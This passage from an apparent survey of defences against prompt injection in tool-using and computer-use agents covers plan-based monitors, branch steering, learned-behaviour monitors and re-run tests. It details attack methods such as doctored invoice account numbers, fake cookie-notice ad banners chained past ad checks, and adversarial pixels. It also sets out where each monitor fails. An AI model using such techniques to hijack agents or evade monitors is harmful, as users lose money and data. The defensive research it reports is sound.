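Ambiguity in a user's request is harder to remove. A rule can state whether `ps` may change a particular file's permissions, but "Pay the plumber's invoice" doesn't specify whether a deposit counts as part of the job. The planner can turn some of the request into exact rules, such as allowing one payment of no more than £500 from this bank account. If the user gave no limit, the planner has to guess one, and a wrong guess leads to false alarms or missed attacks. A person or model still has to judge any condition that is hard to state exactly, and an attacker may be able to fool a model.

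A plan is also not tested before it is used. Sekar could test specifications on training data and correct them before the evaluation, and an administrator can use the same specification for years. The plan for the plumber's invoice is used only once, so nobody discovers beforehand that it doesn't allow for a login page or a cookie notice. A designer can write general rules for many tasks, such as requiring the user's approval for any payment to a new account, and test those on past runs, but the part of the plan that is specific to the request remains untested.

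Wagner and Dean's guarantee against false alarms has no equivalent for agents. Their tool could list everything an uncorrupted program might do because the program's code determines it. A language model chooses an agent's actions, so static analysis of the agent's client software would show only that the software can carry out whatever click or keystroke the model returns. It cannot separate the actions that serve the user from those that serve an attacker.

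The remaining difference is how much the author of the specification knows in advance. An administrator can list the files a mail server may write to because the administrator knows them before the server starts. When the task is paying a plumber, a planner has to leave the account number blank, and the agent fills it in from the invoice. A designer can restrict the blank to accounts the user has paid before, but that doesn't help when the plumber is new.

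## Checking actions against a plan made before the screen is read

An injection can steer only a model that reads it. If a planner works from the user's request alone, before the agent opens an e-mail or a web page, the injection cannot add a step to the plan. A plan made this way is a trusted plan. If a hijacked agent later does something that isn't in the trusted plan, a monitor can detect the mismatch, however persuasive the injection was.

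Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, express the idea as a formula. Let *I* be the user's request, *T* the list of available tools with their descriptions, and *C* the untrusted content. An ordinary agent chooses its actions with all three in view. The planner *P* instead produces a set of expected actions

*S* = *P*(*I*, *T*).

*C* does not appear on the right-hand side, so an attacker who can change only *C* cannot change *S*. This holds even if the planner would obey any injection it saw. The guarantee fails if the attacker can change *I* or *T*, for example through a browser extension that forges the user's request or a tool description that contains hidden instructions.

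The drawback is that the planner can't see the screen, and how much that matters depends on what the screen would have supplied. If only a value is missing, such as the amount on an invoice, the planner can leave a blank for it. If the planner doesn't know what state the computer is in, such as whether a browser is already open, it can write a branch for each possibility. But when a user asks the agent to install a program by following a forum thread, a plan made in advance can't contain the steps, because they are in the thread. A planner that read the thread would lose its protection against hijacking.

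### A plan with one branch

Suppose the user again asks the agent to pay the plumber's invoice that came by e-mail this week. The user has paid this firm, Hale Plumbing, before, and the genuine invoice is for £180. A planner that has seen only the request might write:

1. Open the mail program and find this week's invoice from the plumber.
2. Read the firm's name, the amount and the account number from the invoice.
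3. Open the payment form on the bank's website.
4. Check whether the firm's name is among the saved payees. If it is, choose the saved payee. If not, enter the name and account number from the invoice as a new payee.
5. Enter the amount and click Pay. (Limit: one payment, no more than £500.)

A monitor checks four possible actions against this plan:

| Action | Does the plan allow it? | Is it an attack? | Result |
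|---|---|---|---|
| Choose Hale Plumbing from the saved payees and pay £180 | Yes | No | Correctly allowed |
| Pay a £900 "new customer deposit" to another account | No | Yes | Correct alarm |
| Click "Not now" on a notice about the bank's new app | No | No | False alarm |
| Enter "Hale Plumbing Services" as a new payee, with the attacker's account number, and pay £180 | Yes | Yes | Missed attack |

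In the missed attack, the attacker has changed both the firm's name and the account number on the invoice. The new name isn't among the saved payees, so the agent takes the other branch of step 4 and enters the attacker's account number. The attacker could not write the plan, but the changed name determines which branch the agent takes, so every action is still in the plan.

The planner could prevent the false alarm by adding a rule that the agent may dismiss any notice. An attacker could then disguise a link as a notice, and the plan would allow the agent to click it.

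### PlanGuard

PlanGuard applies this kind of check to agents that call tools. It leaves the agent free to read untrusted content and even to be fooled by it, and intervenes only when the agent tries to act:

1. A separate planner reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and returns the set of tool calls it expects, with their arguments.
2. The agent works as usual, and PlanGuard intercepts each tool call before it runs.
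3. If the call is identical to one in the set, PlanGuard allows it. If the set contains no call to that tool, PlanGuard blocks it.
4. If the planner expected the tool but with different arguments, a language model called the intent verifier decides. It receives the user's request, the expected calls, the agent's call and the reasoning the agent wrote before it.

The intent verifier exists because two models rarely write the same thing identically. The planner might write a date as "last_week" and the agent as "lastweek", and a rule that requires an exact match would block the call.

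Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 injection cases with 17 tools for the users' tasks and 62 for the attackers' goals. They used DeepSeek-V3.2 throughout and made the agent unusually likely to follow injected commands by adding "If the tool's return contains a command, you MUST execute it" to its instructions. Without a defence, 72.8% of the attacks succeeded. Those that aimed to steal data succeeded more often (88.7%) than those that aimed to do direct harm, such as transferring money (56.9%), apparently because the model used dangerous tools less readily. With PlanGuard, no attack succeeded.

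The rules alone also stopped every attack, but they raised false alarms in 27% of the harmless cases in the direct-harm group and 38% in the data-theft group. The intent verifier cut these rates to 0.97% and 3.28%, with an overall rate of 1.49%.

The attackers' goals mostly involve tools that the user's task doesn't need, so the check on the tool's name probably caught most of the attacks. The result is therefore good evidence that PlanGuard catches calls to unexpected tools, but much weaker evidence that it catches attacks that use an expected tool for another purpose. The £900 deposit is an attack of this second kind. The plan already includes a call to the payment tool, so only the intent verifier could stop it.

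Unlike the planner, the intent verifier reads text that an attacker may have influenced, namely the call's arguments and the agent's reasoning. Gong and Deng argue, without testing it, that an attacker would struggle to fit a persuasive message into an argument, since a field for a date or a currency rejects long text. That is plausible for dates but not for the body of an e-mail, which is free text, as is the agent's reasoning.

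The published procedure also never removes a call from the set once the agent has made it. If an injection made the agent repeat an approved payment, the second payment would pass as an exact match. A limit on the number of payments, like the one in step 5 of the plumber's plan, would fix this.

Gong and Deng acknowledge that they cannot check the values in a request such as "Pay the bill in the email". The plan can include a payment, but not its amount or recipient. Almost every action by a computer-use agent would have the same problem, because its main tool is `click`. Every plan would contain `click`, but a planner that has not seen the screen cannot predict the coordinates, so nearly every click would go to the intent verifier.

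### Writing the whole plan in advance

A designer can also stop the agent from choosing its own actions. In CaMeL, an earlier system for agents that call tools, a planner turns the user's request into a complete program, and ordinary software runs that program line by line. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted the design to computer use in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. Their version has three parts:

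- The planner, a language model, writes the whole program in one pass and never sees the screen.
- The screen reader, a separate model that can interpret images, answers questions that the planner wrote in advance, such as "Where is the search box?"
- The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and uses the answers to fill in coordinates and choose branches.

The planner is instructed to build each part of the program from three operations: observe, verify and act. To deal with a cookie notice, for example, the program first asks the screen reader to describe the page. It then calls `verify_hypothesis`, in which a model compares that description with the statement "a cookie notice is visible" and returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN. If the result is OK, the program asks where the accept button is and clicks there.

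In CaMeL, an injection may completely mislead the screen reader, but the screen reader can only answer the question it is given and can't add a line to the program. CaMeL therefore prevents a mismatch between plan and action, whereas PlanGuard detects one after it arises. Under CaMeL, an injection that demands a new action has no effect, and the user doesn't learn of the attempted attack unless a separate check reports it.

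Planning for every possible screen makes the programs long. They averaged 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, five tool calls and four branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo, where the agent calls named tools. About half the steps in a computer-use plan are fallbacks that a given run never reaches.

### How much performance survives

Foerster and colleagues tested the design on the 339 OSWorld tasks that a script could grade. They first let three ordinary agents attempt each task once, with at most 15 steps, and then ran the planned version on the tasks each agent had solved:

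| Screen reader | Tasks solved without a fixed plan | Solved again with a plan, one attempt | Solved again with a plan, at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 (28%) | 62 (57%) |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 22 (29%) | 48 (63%) |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 25 (42%) | 39 (65%) |

The paper's main claim, that the design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, is based on five attempts with Claude. Someone has to identify which attempt succeeded, and on a real computer the failed attempts may have side effects, such as a payment made twice. The figure for one attempt is a better guide to everyday use, but it slightly understates how well the planned version compares, because the ordinary agents might also fail some of these tasks on another attempt.

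The paper also reports that small open models improved by up to 19%. That figure compares three attempts with a plan to one attempt without a plan. With one attempt in both cases, UI-TARS solved 51 of the 339 tasks with a plan and 60 without.

The planner's quality mattered more than the screen reader's. On the 60 tasks that UI-TARS had solved alone, the three screen readers solved between 65% and 68% in five attempts. But when Foerster and colleagues compared nine planners on 17 tasks, GPT-5 solved 12, Grok-4 solved 10 and the others solved between four and six. All nine date from 2025, so newer models would probably do better. The instructions to the planner mattered too. UI-TARS solved 35 of its 60 tasks in three attempts with the observe-verify-act method, but only 11 without it.

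A plan made before the screen is read can lead an agent away from the right page. In one failure, the task was "Browse the natural products database", and the browser was already open at drugs.com, where the right page was several links deep under a list of drug categories. The planners didn't have this information, so they tended to leave the site and search the web for other natural-products databases from their training data. An agent that could see the screen might have noticed the category list.

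### What an attacker can still achieve

With a fixed plan, the attacker has to work with the actions the planner has already written. Foerster and colleagues list six goals and what each requires:

| Attacker's goal | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Send the agent to the attacker's website | One false answer about a common element, such as a cookie notice |
| Make the agent click an element of the attacker's choice | Altered pixels that also get past any checks, if the element is hard to imitate |
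| Make the task fail | One false answer that leads the program into a dead end |
| Transfer money or submit a form | A plan that already includes this step, at least two false answers that fit together, and a user who is logged in |
| Steal data | A plan that reads something and later sends something, with false answers at both steps |
| Add an action that the plan doesn't contain | Impossible |

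An attacker can sometimes steal money without making the screen reader give two false answers. Two are needed when the attacker has to mislead it about both the recipient and the confirm button. When the account number comes from an invoice, the attacker only has to change the invoice. The screen reader then reports the altered number correctly, and the plan already includes clicking the genuine Pay button.

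### Branch steering

Foerster and colleagues use the term branch steering for attacks that change what the screen reader reports, so that the program follows a branch the attacker prefers. The renamed plumbing firm is a simple example. Their own attack exploits cookie notices, which a plan has to deal with on almost every website:

1. The attacker buys an advertising banner and makes it look like a cookie notice.
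2. The program asks the screen reader to find the button that accepts cookies.
3. The screen reader returns the position of the fake button in the banner.
4. The program clicks there, as planned, and the agent lands on the attacker's website.

Sites that host advertisements usually check where the banners lead. The attacker can get round this by linking the first banner to a harmless site with laxer checks and placing a second fake notice there that links to the attacker's page. This works because the program queries the screen reader about cookies on every new page, and the screen reader responds each time without any information about where the agent is supposed to be.

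A subtler attack changes the pixels of a banner so that they look like noise to a person but mislead the model. On drugs.com, such a banner made UI-TARS click on a particular drug instead of the natural products database that the program had specified. The model's output included a plausible reason for the click, that the drug was listed as a natural product. The attacker needs access to the model's internal parameters to compute the pixels, and those parameters are public for UI-TARS.

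Foerster and colleagues tried to catch these attacks by using other models to check the screen reader. In one version, the checker compares the screen reader's answer with the Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's structured description of the page, which may label a banner as an advertisement. It flagged six of ten attacks that used standard Google banners, but also four of 17 harmless tasks. Attackers can avoid the label by using banners that contain their own web code. To catch these, the researchers added a model that checks the screenshot, and the combination flagged five of ten attacks and three of 17 harmless tasks. Nearly all the false alarms came from genuine cookie notices that a checker misclassified as fake. The pixel attack evaded both versions. The samples are tiny, but the results suggest that these checks are far from reliable.

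A follow-up, *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), presents COBRA, which attaches constraints to the branches. For instance, a permission the agent needs in one branch should expire when the program moves to another. COBRA retained 97% of the task performance of Foerster's system and raised false alarms in four of 138 harmless cases (2.9%). Where possible, its plans also use values from the user's request, such as a shipping address, so the altered invoice would have had no effect if the user had typed the plumber's account number.

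### Planning one step at a time

*Secure-CUA* (2026) describes a planner that sees part of the screen, with the untrusted regions masked, and writes code for only one action at a time. If it needs information from a masked region, it sends a question to an isolated reader, which sees that region but not the user's task. The answer can influence the planner's next action only through a comparison with text the planner wrote, for example to check whether the status is "paid", so an injected sentence would fail to match.

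With this approach, the planner does not have to predict the whole task, but it depends on masking every region where an outsider can write, including banners inside otherwise trustworthy pages. The planner also has to handle values it cannot see. In an example from *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), the agent installs a text editor add-on by typing a download command. Part of the web address comes from a masked region, so the planner inserts it by reference without reading it. An injection in that text cannot change the planner's decisions, but a false address could still make the command download the wrong file unless another rule stops it.

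Planning step by step can require processing much more text. Foerster and colleagues also adapted Fides, a system that calls the planner again before every action and hides the values that earlier actions returned. It solved 40 of 60 tasks in five attempts, about as many as the single long plan, but processed 29.6 times as much text as the undefended agent, compared with 1.9 times for the single plan. The researchers also had to let the planner see some yes-or-no answers about the screen. Enough of these answers could reveal the hidden text piece by piece, so the researchers limited how often the planner could ask.

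*ActGuard* (2026) allows more flexibility. At each step, the agent predicts which tools it might use next, and a monitor compares its next choice with that prediction. An unexpected tool prompts closer scrutiny rather than an automatic block. The agent makes the prediction before it sees the result of its current action, so an injection in that result cannot affect the prediction. But the prediction is not a trusted plan, because it draws on everything the agent has read so far, and an injection from an earlier step could have shaped it.

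Another option is to restrict the agent's tools without predicting its steps. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that it is enough, when the agent first reads untrusted content, to permanently withdraw the tools an injection could exploit. The proof covers any plan, but it assumes that the planner is trusted and that each injection triggers one tool call on a schedule fixed in advance. In the plumber's invoice example, the agent would lose the payment tool as soon as it opened the e-mail, and the user would have to make the payment.

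### Learning what is permitted from past runs

A monitor can also learn what an agent normally does and use that in place of a plan. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) presents Praetor, which monitors an agent's tool calls using the method that Forrest and colleagues used on system calls. It records harmless runs and notes each tool call along with the three before it. Suppose a customer-service agent always reads a ticket, writes a summary and then sends an e-mail. If an injection makes it send an e-mail straight after reading the ticket, Praetor blocks the call because no recorded run contains that sequence.

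Praetor also checks the arguments, which Forrest's method ignored. A number must fall within the range seen in the recorded runs, widened by 5%. Ordinary text must be close in meaning to earlier text, as measured by a small language model. A value in a sensitive field, such as a file path, must exactly match one seen before.

This works better the more repetitive the agent's job is. Across customer service, system administration and database work, Praetor cut the attack success rate from 79.0% to 2.2%. With Praetor, the rate was higher for agents whose tasks vary more, at 8.6% for a travel planner and 12.6% for a research agent. Praetor also made two of 100 harmless customer-service tasks fail by blocking a call they needed. When Dang replaced a fifth of the agent's tools, this failure rate rose to 24%, then fell to 3.8% after a person approved 350 new sequences, which took an estimated nine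 hours. Of the variants made by rewording malicious text with synonyms, 18% got past the check on meaning.

A trusted plan is specific to what the user wants today, unlike Praetor's records, which describe the agent's job. If the agent has often paid Hale Plumbing, Praetor may allow another payment when the user only asked for a summary of the week's e-mails. A planner given that request would not have included a payment. But the records also contain ordinary interruptions that a planner might omit because it hasn't seen the screen, such as a notice the agent has dismissed a hundred times.

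Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, try to combine learned behaviour with the current request. Their monitor records where each argument came from, whether the user's request, a trusted source such as the address book, or untrusted content such as an e-mail. Each action then passes through up to three checks:

1. A classifier trained on earlier runs, both harmless and attacked, looks at the sequence of tools and the origin of the arguments. It allows the action, blocks it or marks it as unclear.
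2. If the action is unclear, the monitor allows it when its sensitive values appeared in earlier harmless runs and come from a trusted source.
3. A language model judges the remaining actions against the user's request.

A value's origin matters because the same value can be harmless in one task and part of an attack in another. In one Agent-Sentry example, some users want to e-mail a woman called Lily. In another run, the user asks the agent to delete a calendar event, and an injection tells it to e-mail Lily a message from the attacker. A list of approved recipients would have to allow both e-mails or block both. Agent-Sentry detects that Lily's address came from untrusted content, passes the case to the judge, and blocks the e-mail because the user never asked for one.

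On 5,380 recorded runs, Agent-Sentry blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of harmless runs, and it needed the judge for only 3.1% of decisions. When it had learned only from its own data, it did worse on task sets written by other researchers, AgentDojo and the less predictable AgentDyn, where it blocked 90.9% of attacks and allowed 64.4% of harmless runs. A version with hand-written patterns in place of the trained classifier blocked 95.0% of attacks and allowed 79.1% of harmless runs. One reason Agent-Sentry blocked harmless runs is that AgentDojo's users often ask the agent to pay a bill using an account number from a file, which makes a legitimate payment look like an injected one.

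On the same two task sets, Sequeira and colleagues found that the original CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks and completed 31.0% of harmless runs. Agent-Sentry, which had some of these tasks in its training data, blocked 91% to 93% of attacks and allowed 69% to 87% of harmless runs, depending on the version. The fixed plan gives stronger protection but prevents much more legitimate work, at least on tasks where the agent has to react to what it finds.

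Agent-Sentry relies on the agent to report where its values came from, and a hijacked agent may report this wrongly. The monitor therefore checks whether a value appears in the source the agent named, which catches some false reports but not all. When an account number comes from an unfamiliar invoice, the judge looks for signs of an injection, such as a command in the middle of ordinary text. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that this won't reliably stop a fake invoice that looks like a real one.

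Praetor and Agent-Sentry both need named tools, so another model would have to infer from the screen what each click did before either system could learn anything useful from a computer-use agent's log.

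## Checking each action against the user's request

A monitor can also work without a plan by comparing each action the agent proposes with the user's request. Because it can see the current screen, it can allow for a login page or cookie notice that a planner didn't foresee. But it has to judge at every step whether a click serves a request as loose as "Pay the plumber's invoice that came by e-mail this week", and the evidence it uses may include text that an attacker wrote.

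### Three conditions for an aligned action

Ning and colleagues, whose monitor supplied the earlier example of scoring an alarm, define what it means for an action to fit a request. Their monitor knows the request, the history of the run, the current screenshot and the proposed action, but it has to decide before the action has any consequences. An action is aligned if it meets three conditions:

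1. The agent takes it to serve the user's request, and not because of other directives such as injected instructions.
2. It has no consequences that the user did not authorise or would not want.
3. It can reasonably count as a contribution to the task, whether direct or indirect.

An action that breaks any of these conditions is misaligned, or "off-task" in the earlier example. An agent breaks the first condition if it pays a £900 deposit because of an instruction in an e-mail, the second if it accidentally clicks "Pay all outstanding bills", and the third if it opens a music player halfway through the payment.

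The first condition concerns the cause of an action, which a screenshot doesn't show. An agent would make the same click to open the bank's payment form whether it was paying the invoice or the deposit. The monitor has to infer the cause from the instructions visible on the screen and the agent's steps so far.

The third condition is deliberately lenient. Ning and colleagues told the people who labelled their test data to prefer "aligned" whenever an action could plausibly support the task, and to accept exploration, preparation and attempts to recover from errors. A stricter rule would flag many ordinary actions, because agents often take detours.

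### How DeAction works

DeAction, the monitor built on this definition, doesn't read the agent's step reasoning, so it also works with agents that write none. It handles each proposed action like this:

1. A language model makes a fast check. If the action is clearly a necessary or standard step, such as opening the mail program when the task is to send an e-mail, DeAction lets it run. The model may write only one sentence of explanation, which keeps this stage quick.
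2. If the fast check doesn't clear the action, a model analyses it in four parts. It looks for injected instructions in the screenshot, works out what the command does, predicts the consequences, and decides whether all this fits the request.
3. If the action is misaligned, DeAction sends the analysis back to the agent as feedback. The agent proposes another action, which goes through the same checks. In the live tests, this could happen up to three times per step.
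4. After an action runs, another model compares the screenshots from before and after it, and adds a short description of what happened to the history.

These descriptions average 41 tokens (the units of text a model processes), compared with more than 1,000 for a screenshot. On a sample of 566 steps, DeAction detected misaligned actions best when its history contained actions and descriptions. Giving it the old screenshots instead made it less accurate and raised the time per step from 11 to 18 seconds. A history of actions alone gave the worst results.

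The four-part analysis mostly clears actions that the fast check was unsure about. On the same sample, the fast check alone had a recall of 86.7% and a precision of 70.6%. Adding the analysis lowered recall to 75.1% and raised precision to 85.4%.

Under DeAction's instructions, advertisements and random pop-ups count as injected content, and even clicking a pop-up's close button counts as a deviation from the task. In the plumber example, an agent that clicks "Not now" on a notice about the bank's new app might therefore set off a false alarm, as it did when the monitor used a trusted plan.

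### Results on recorded steps

The 2,264 labelled steps in the earlier example come from MisActBench, a test set of 558 runs. To collect the attacks, Ning and colleagues ran several agents on four existing sets of injection tests and kept only the runs in which the attack succeeded. MisActBench is therefore a poor guide to hijacks that begin and then fail, which a monitor should also catch.

Three people labelled each step independently, and their agreement was high (Fleiss' kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The researchers tried to make the accidents they inserted into harmless runs look natural. In one, the user asks the agent to extract a video's subtitles to a separate file. The agent does so, then deletes the original video as if tidying up.

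Ning and colleagues adapted two older methods for comparison. Task Shield breaks the user's task and the agent's action into small instructions and checks whether each part of the action serves a part of the task. InferAct uses what the agent has done to infer what task it seems to be working on, then compares that with the user's real request. The table gives the results with two versions of the same underlying model. The false-positive rates are derived from the published percentages.

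| Method | Recall, GPT-5.1 Thinking | False-positive rate, GPT-5.1 Thinking | Recall, GPT-5.1 Instant | False-positive rate, GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task Shield | 73.6% | 37% | 88.8% | 66% |
| InferAct | 70.1% | 44% | 87.3% | 65% |
| DeAction | 76.8% | 7% | 86.4% | 25% |

DeAction's main advantage over the two older methods is that it raises fewer false alarms. Ning and colleagues report that, across four underlying models, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 9 to 16 points higher than that of the better older method. Both older methods were designed for other kinds of agent, and the researchers adapted them only by changing their prompts and adding screenshots, so the comparison probably understates how well they could perform.

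DeAction was best at detecting actions that followed an attacker's injected instructions. It caught 89.9% of these, compared with 73.8% of accidentally harmful actions and 67.7% of harmless but irrelevant ones. An injection usually leaves text on the screen that conflicts with the user's request, whereas an agent that opens the wrong program leaves no such clue.

DeAction was less good at telling attacks from accidents. When Ning and colleagues asked it to classify the misaligned actions it had caught, 96% of the actions it labelled as attacks were attacks, but it correctly labelled only 71% of the attacks. Someone who investigated only the actions with that label would miss more than a quarter of the attacks DeAction had detected.

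### Results with live agents

Ning and colleagues ran the live attack tests on the 50 high-risk RedTeamCUA cases described earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the attack in 60% of them without a defence and in 6% with DeAction. The rate fell from 42% to 4% for OpenAI's agent and from 32% to 2% for OpenCUA-72B, an open model. The agents also completed more of the users' tasks under attack, with Claude's share rising from 44% to 76%. This is because an agent that receives useful feedback can drop the attacker's goal and return to the task.

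Task Shield and InferAct each caught almost nine in ten misaligned steps on MisActBench, but with the same underlying model, each left OpenCUA's attack success rate at 22%. The reason is unclear, but a monitor's recall on recorded steps is evidently a poor predictor of how many attacks it will stop.

With DeAction, Claude's success rate on OSWorld tasks without attacks fell from 42.9% to 40.7%, while the other two agents did slightly better. The researchers took the figures without a defence from OSWorld's public leaderboard and did not repeat those runs, so differences of a few points mean little.

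DeAction flagged 16% of all steps in the live tests, with similar rates under attack (17.8%) and without attacks (15.9%). Nobody labelled the steps in the attack-free runs, so the number of false alarms there is unknown. Some of those alarms probably caught real errors by the agents. But the live tests used GPT-5.1 Instant, and with that model DeAction had flagged 25% of aligned steps on MisActBench, so I expect many were false. Either way, when attacks are rare, an alarm on about one step in six is poor evidence of intrusion.

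The agents could do so well despite so many alarms because of the correction loop. After a false alarm, the agent tries the step again and the task continues. For 78% of the flagged actions, the agents produced a correction that DeAction accepted, usually on the first attempt. If DeAction instead stopped the run or asked the user to step in at each alarm, the agents would be much less useful.

The checks took an average of 7.2 of the 28.1 seconds per step. Using a smaller model for the fast check and the descriptions cut the estimated cost from about 1.1 cents to 0.4 cents per step. In live tests with this cheaper version, the attack success rate was 8% for all three agents.

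### Hiding the untrusted content from the monitor

DeAction reads the same screen as the agent, so an injection can target both. Ning and colleagues found that well-disguised instructions sometimes got past both the fast check and the search for injections. A designer can prevent this by showing the monitor only the request and the agent's actions. Meta took this approach in AlignmentCheck, part of LlamaFirewall, an open-source toolkit it released in 2025. AlignmentCheck evaluates whether the agent's behaviour still serves the user's goal, without reading the injected content.

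This makes it harder for an attacker to persuade the monitor. The e-mail may contain a persuasive argument for paying a £900 deposit, but the monitor receives only the user's request to pay an invoice and the agent's payment of £900 to a new account. The monitor also doesn't need to recognise the wording of an attack. Some of the attacker's text may still reach it, for example in the body of a message the agent is about to send. If the monitor also reads the agent's reasoning, a persuaded agent may repeat the attacker's argument there.

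However, the monitor can't check anything against the page. If the plumber's genuine invoice is for £900, the agent's payment looks exactly like the fraudulent deposit, so the monitor must either allow both or flag both. With a computer-use agent, it would often have even less information, because `click(300, 540)` can't be interpreted without the screenshot. It would need a description of the click from a component that processes the screenshot, and an attacker might be able to mislead that component.

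In December 2025, Google described a similar design for the agent in its Chrome browser. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action the agent proposes and can veto it. The critic receives a description of the action but, unlike DeAction's monitor, no raw web content. After a veto, the agent gets feedback and tries again, much as in DeAction's correction loop, and it can hand control back to the user if it keeps failing.

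### Running the agent again without the request

Another way to test whether an action serves the request is to take the request away and see what the agent does. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from the idea that a hijacked agent's next action depends mostly on the injected text. If *T* is the user's task, *A* the agent's past actions and *O* the tool outputs it has read, then after a successful attack

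P(next action | *T*, *A*, *O*) ≈ P(next action | *O*).

In a harmless run, the action should be much less likely without *T* and *A*. MELON tests this for agents that call tools:

1. The agent proposes its next tool call as usual, and MELON holds it back.
2. The same model receives the tool outputs with a neutral prompt in place of the user's request. The prompt asks it to summarise the content and carry out any instructions it finds there.
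3. MELON stores any tool calls from this second run.
4. If the agent's proposed call closely resembles a stored one, MELON raises an alarm and stops the agent.

Suppose the e-mail contains a demand for a £900 deposit. The second run reads the demand and tries to pay it. If the agent has proposed the same payment, MELON raises an alarm. If the agent ignores the demand and pays only the invoice, its calls differ from those of the second run, and it can carry on.

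MELON keeps the tool calls from earlier steps because an agent may finish part of the user's task before starting the attacker's, while the second run has no user task and starts the attacker's immediately. It compares only the tool calls, not the accompanying text. When Zhu and colleagues included the text, the attack success rate rose from 0.95% to 17.3%, because the two runs often described the same malicious call in different words.

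In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, MELON cut the attack success rate from 51.0% to 0.95% against the most effective of four types of injection. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 80.4% to 68.0%. MELON's second run roughly doubled the cost of using the model.

MELON raised false alarms in nine of 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms are correct because such requests are dangerous. Users may be wise to avoid such requests, but no attack had occurred, and the agent was doing what the user wanted. An ordinary invoice could also cause a false alarm, since "Please pay £180 within 14 days" is an instruction. The agent might follow it in the second run, which would make the legitimate payment look like an attack.

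The researchers also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed. In 48 of them, the attacker wanted the agent to write something, such as a recommendation for an expensive purchase, so there was no tool call to compare. In ten others, the calls didn't match because the agent used information it already had, while the second run fetched it again.

The paper's subtitle calls the defence provable. This refers to an extended version that repeats the test with *n* different neutral prompts and averages the results. If *θ* is the alarm threshold and *μ* the expected similarity in harmless cases, the chance of a false alarm is at most

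exp(−2*n*(*θ* − *μ*)²).

With 100 prompts, a threshold of 0.5 and an expected similarity of 0.3, the formula gives about 0.03%. But it assumes that the repeated tests are independent. All of them use the same model to read the same text, so an error in one is likely to recur in others. Running the model 100 extra times at every step would also be impractical.

### Running it again with weaker untrusted content

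*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reverses MELON's test. It keeps the user's request and weakens the influence of any instructions in the untrusted content. An action is suspicious if it disappears in the second run, whereas MELON treats an action as suspicious if it still appears.

He and colleagues define the "control effect" of the untrusted content on a tool call *c* as

CE(*c*) = log *p*(*c*) − log *p*₀(*c*),

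where *p* is the chance that the agent makes the call after reading the original content, and *p*₀ is the chance if the content supplied only facts. Suppose the chance of paying the deposit falls from 80% to 2% when the content can no longer give orders. The control effect is then ln(0.80/0.02), or about 3.7. If the chance of paying the invoice falls only from 90% to 85%, its control effect is about 0.06. Commercial models usually don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard runs the agent once more and checks whether the call recurs.

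First, a language model rewrites the untrusted content in up to three ways. It turns structured data, which can resemble a tool call, into ordinary sentences. It changes "You should send the report" to "The text states that the report should be sent." It also weakens claims that one thing requires another. If a page states that the agent can't finish the task without paying A, the rewrite includes only a claim that the payment is related to the task.

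The agent then chooses its next action again, given the same request and past actions but the rewritten content. AttriGuard blocks the original call if the second run doesn't use the same tool. If both the tool and the arguments match, it allows the call. If only the arguments differ, a language model decides whether the original call fits the request. The actual run still uses the original content, because rewriting can lose details such as an account number.

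In the deposit example, the second run would probably still use the payment tool, but to pay the invoice, so the judging model would make the final decision. Given the request and both payments, it would have to identify that a £900 deposit isn't part of the job.

AttriGuard stopped every standard attack in tests with four models, but it reduced the number of completed tasks by about 3% and doubled the text processing. When He and colleagues gave an attacker full knowledge of the defence and many attempts to refine the injection, 6.6% of attacks succeeded against an agent based on Gemini 2.5. For the other defences they tested this way, between 29.5% and 82.0% of attacks succeeded.

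These results leave out requests that let untrusted content fully determine the action or value the attacker wants to control. He and colleagues excluded 62 of 944 AgentDojo attack cases, either for this reason or because the attack needed no tool call. The plumber's invoice with a doctored account number would be excluded for the first reason, because the user has let the invoice determine the account. Rewriting the invoice's sentences leaves the attacker's number in place, so the payment recurs and AttriGuard allows it.

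Neither test transfers easily to computer-use agents. Whether two clicks are identical doesn't reliably show whether they do the same thing, so the monitor would have to interpret both before comparing them. AttriGuard would also have to rewrite text inside a screenshot without changing the buttons around it.

### An authorised payment can depend on a page

Suppose a user asks the agent to pay Alice but doesn't give her account number. The agent has to look it up, so the payment depends on what a tool returns. The user still authorised the payment, because they chose Alice and the lookup only supplied her account number. *APEX* (2026) uses this example to argue that re-run tests measure what caused an action when they should measure whether the user authorised it.

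In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters whether a necessary value, such as an account number, comes from the user or from a legitimate tool. They built 24 pairs of cases, with one case of each kind, in which the agent takes exactly the same authorised action. They removed each source from the model's input in turn and measured how much less likely the action became. The score is the drop from removing the user's request minus the drop from removing untrusted content, so a low score looks more like an attack.

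Getting the value from a tool lowered the score in all 24 pairs with both scoring models, by an average of 1.18 with one and 1.01 with the other. The researchers also tried unauthorised versions, such as a payment to Mallory, whom the user never mentioned. These scored lower still, by a further 0.53 and 0.46 on average, so the score does carry some information about attacks. But the harmless change lowered the score more than the harmful one did. A threshold strict enough to avoid every false alarm caught only 25% of the unauthorised actions with one model and 37.5% with the other.

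This score comes from CausalArmor, a related defence. Ahad and colleagues also tested AttriGuard on the 24 cases, with ten attempts at each. It blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones. The difference is within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that AttriGuard blocks authorised actions more often, but the results also give no evidence that it can distinguish the two in these cases.

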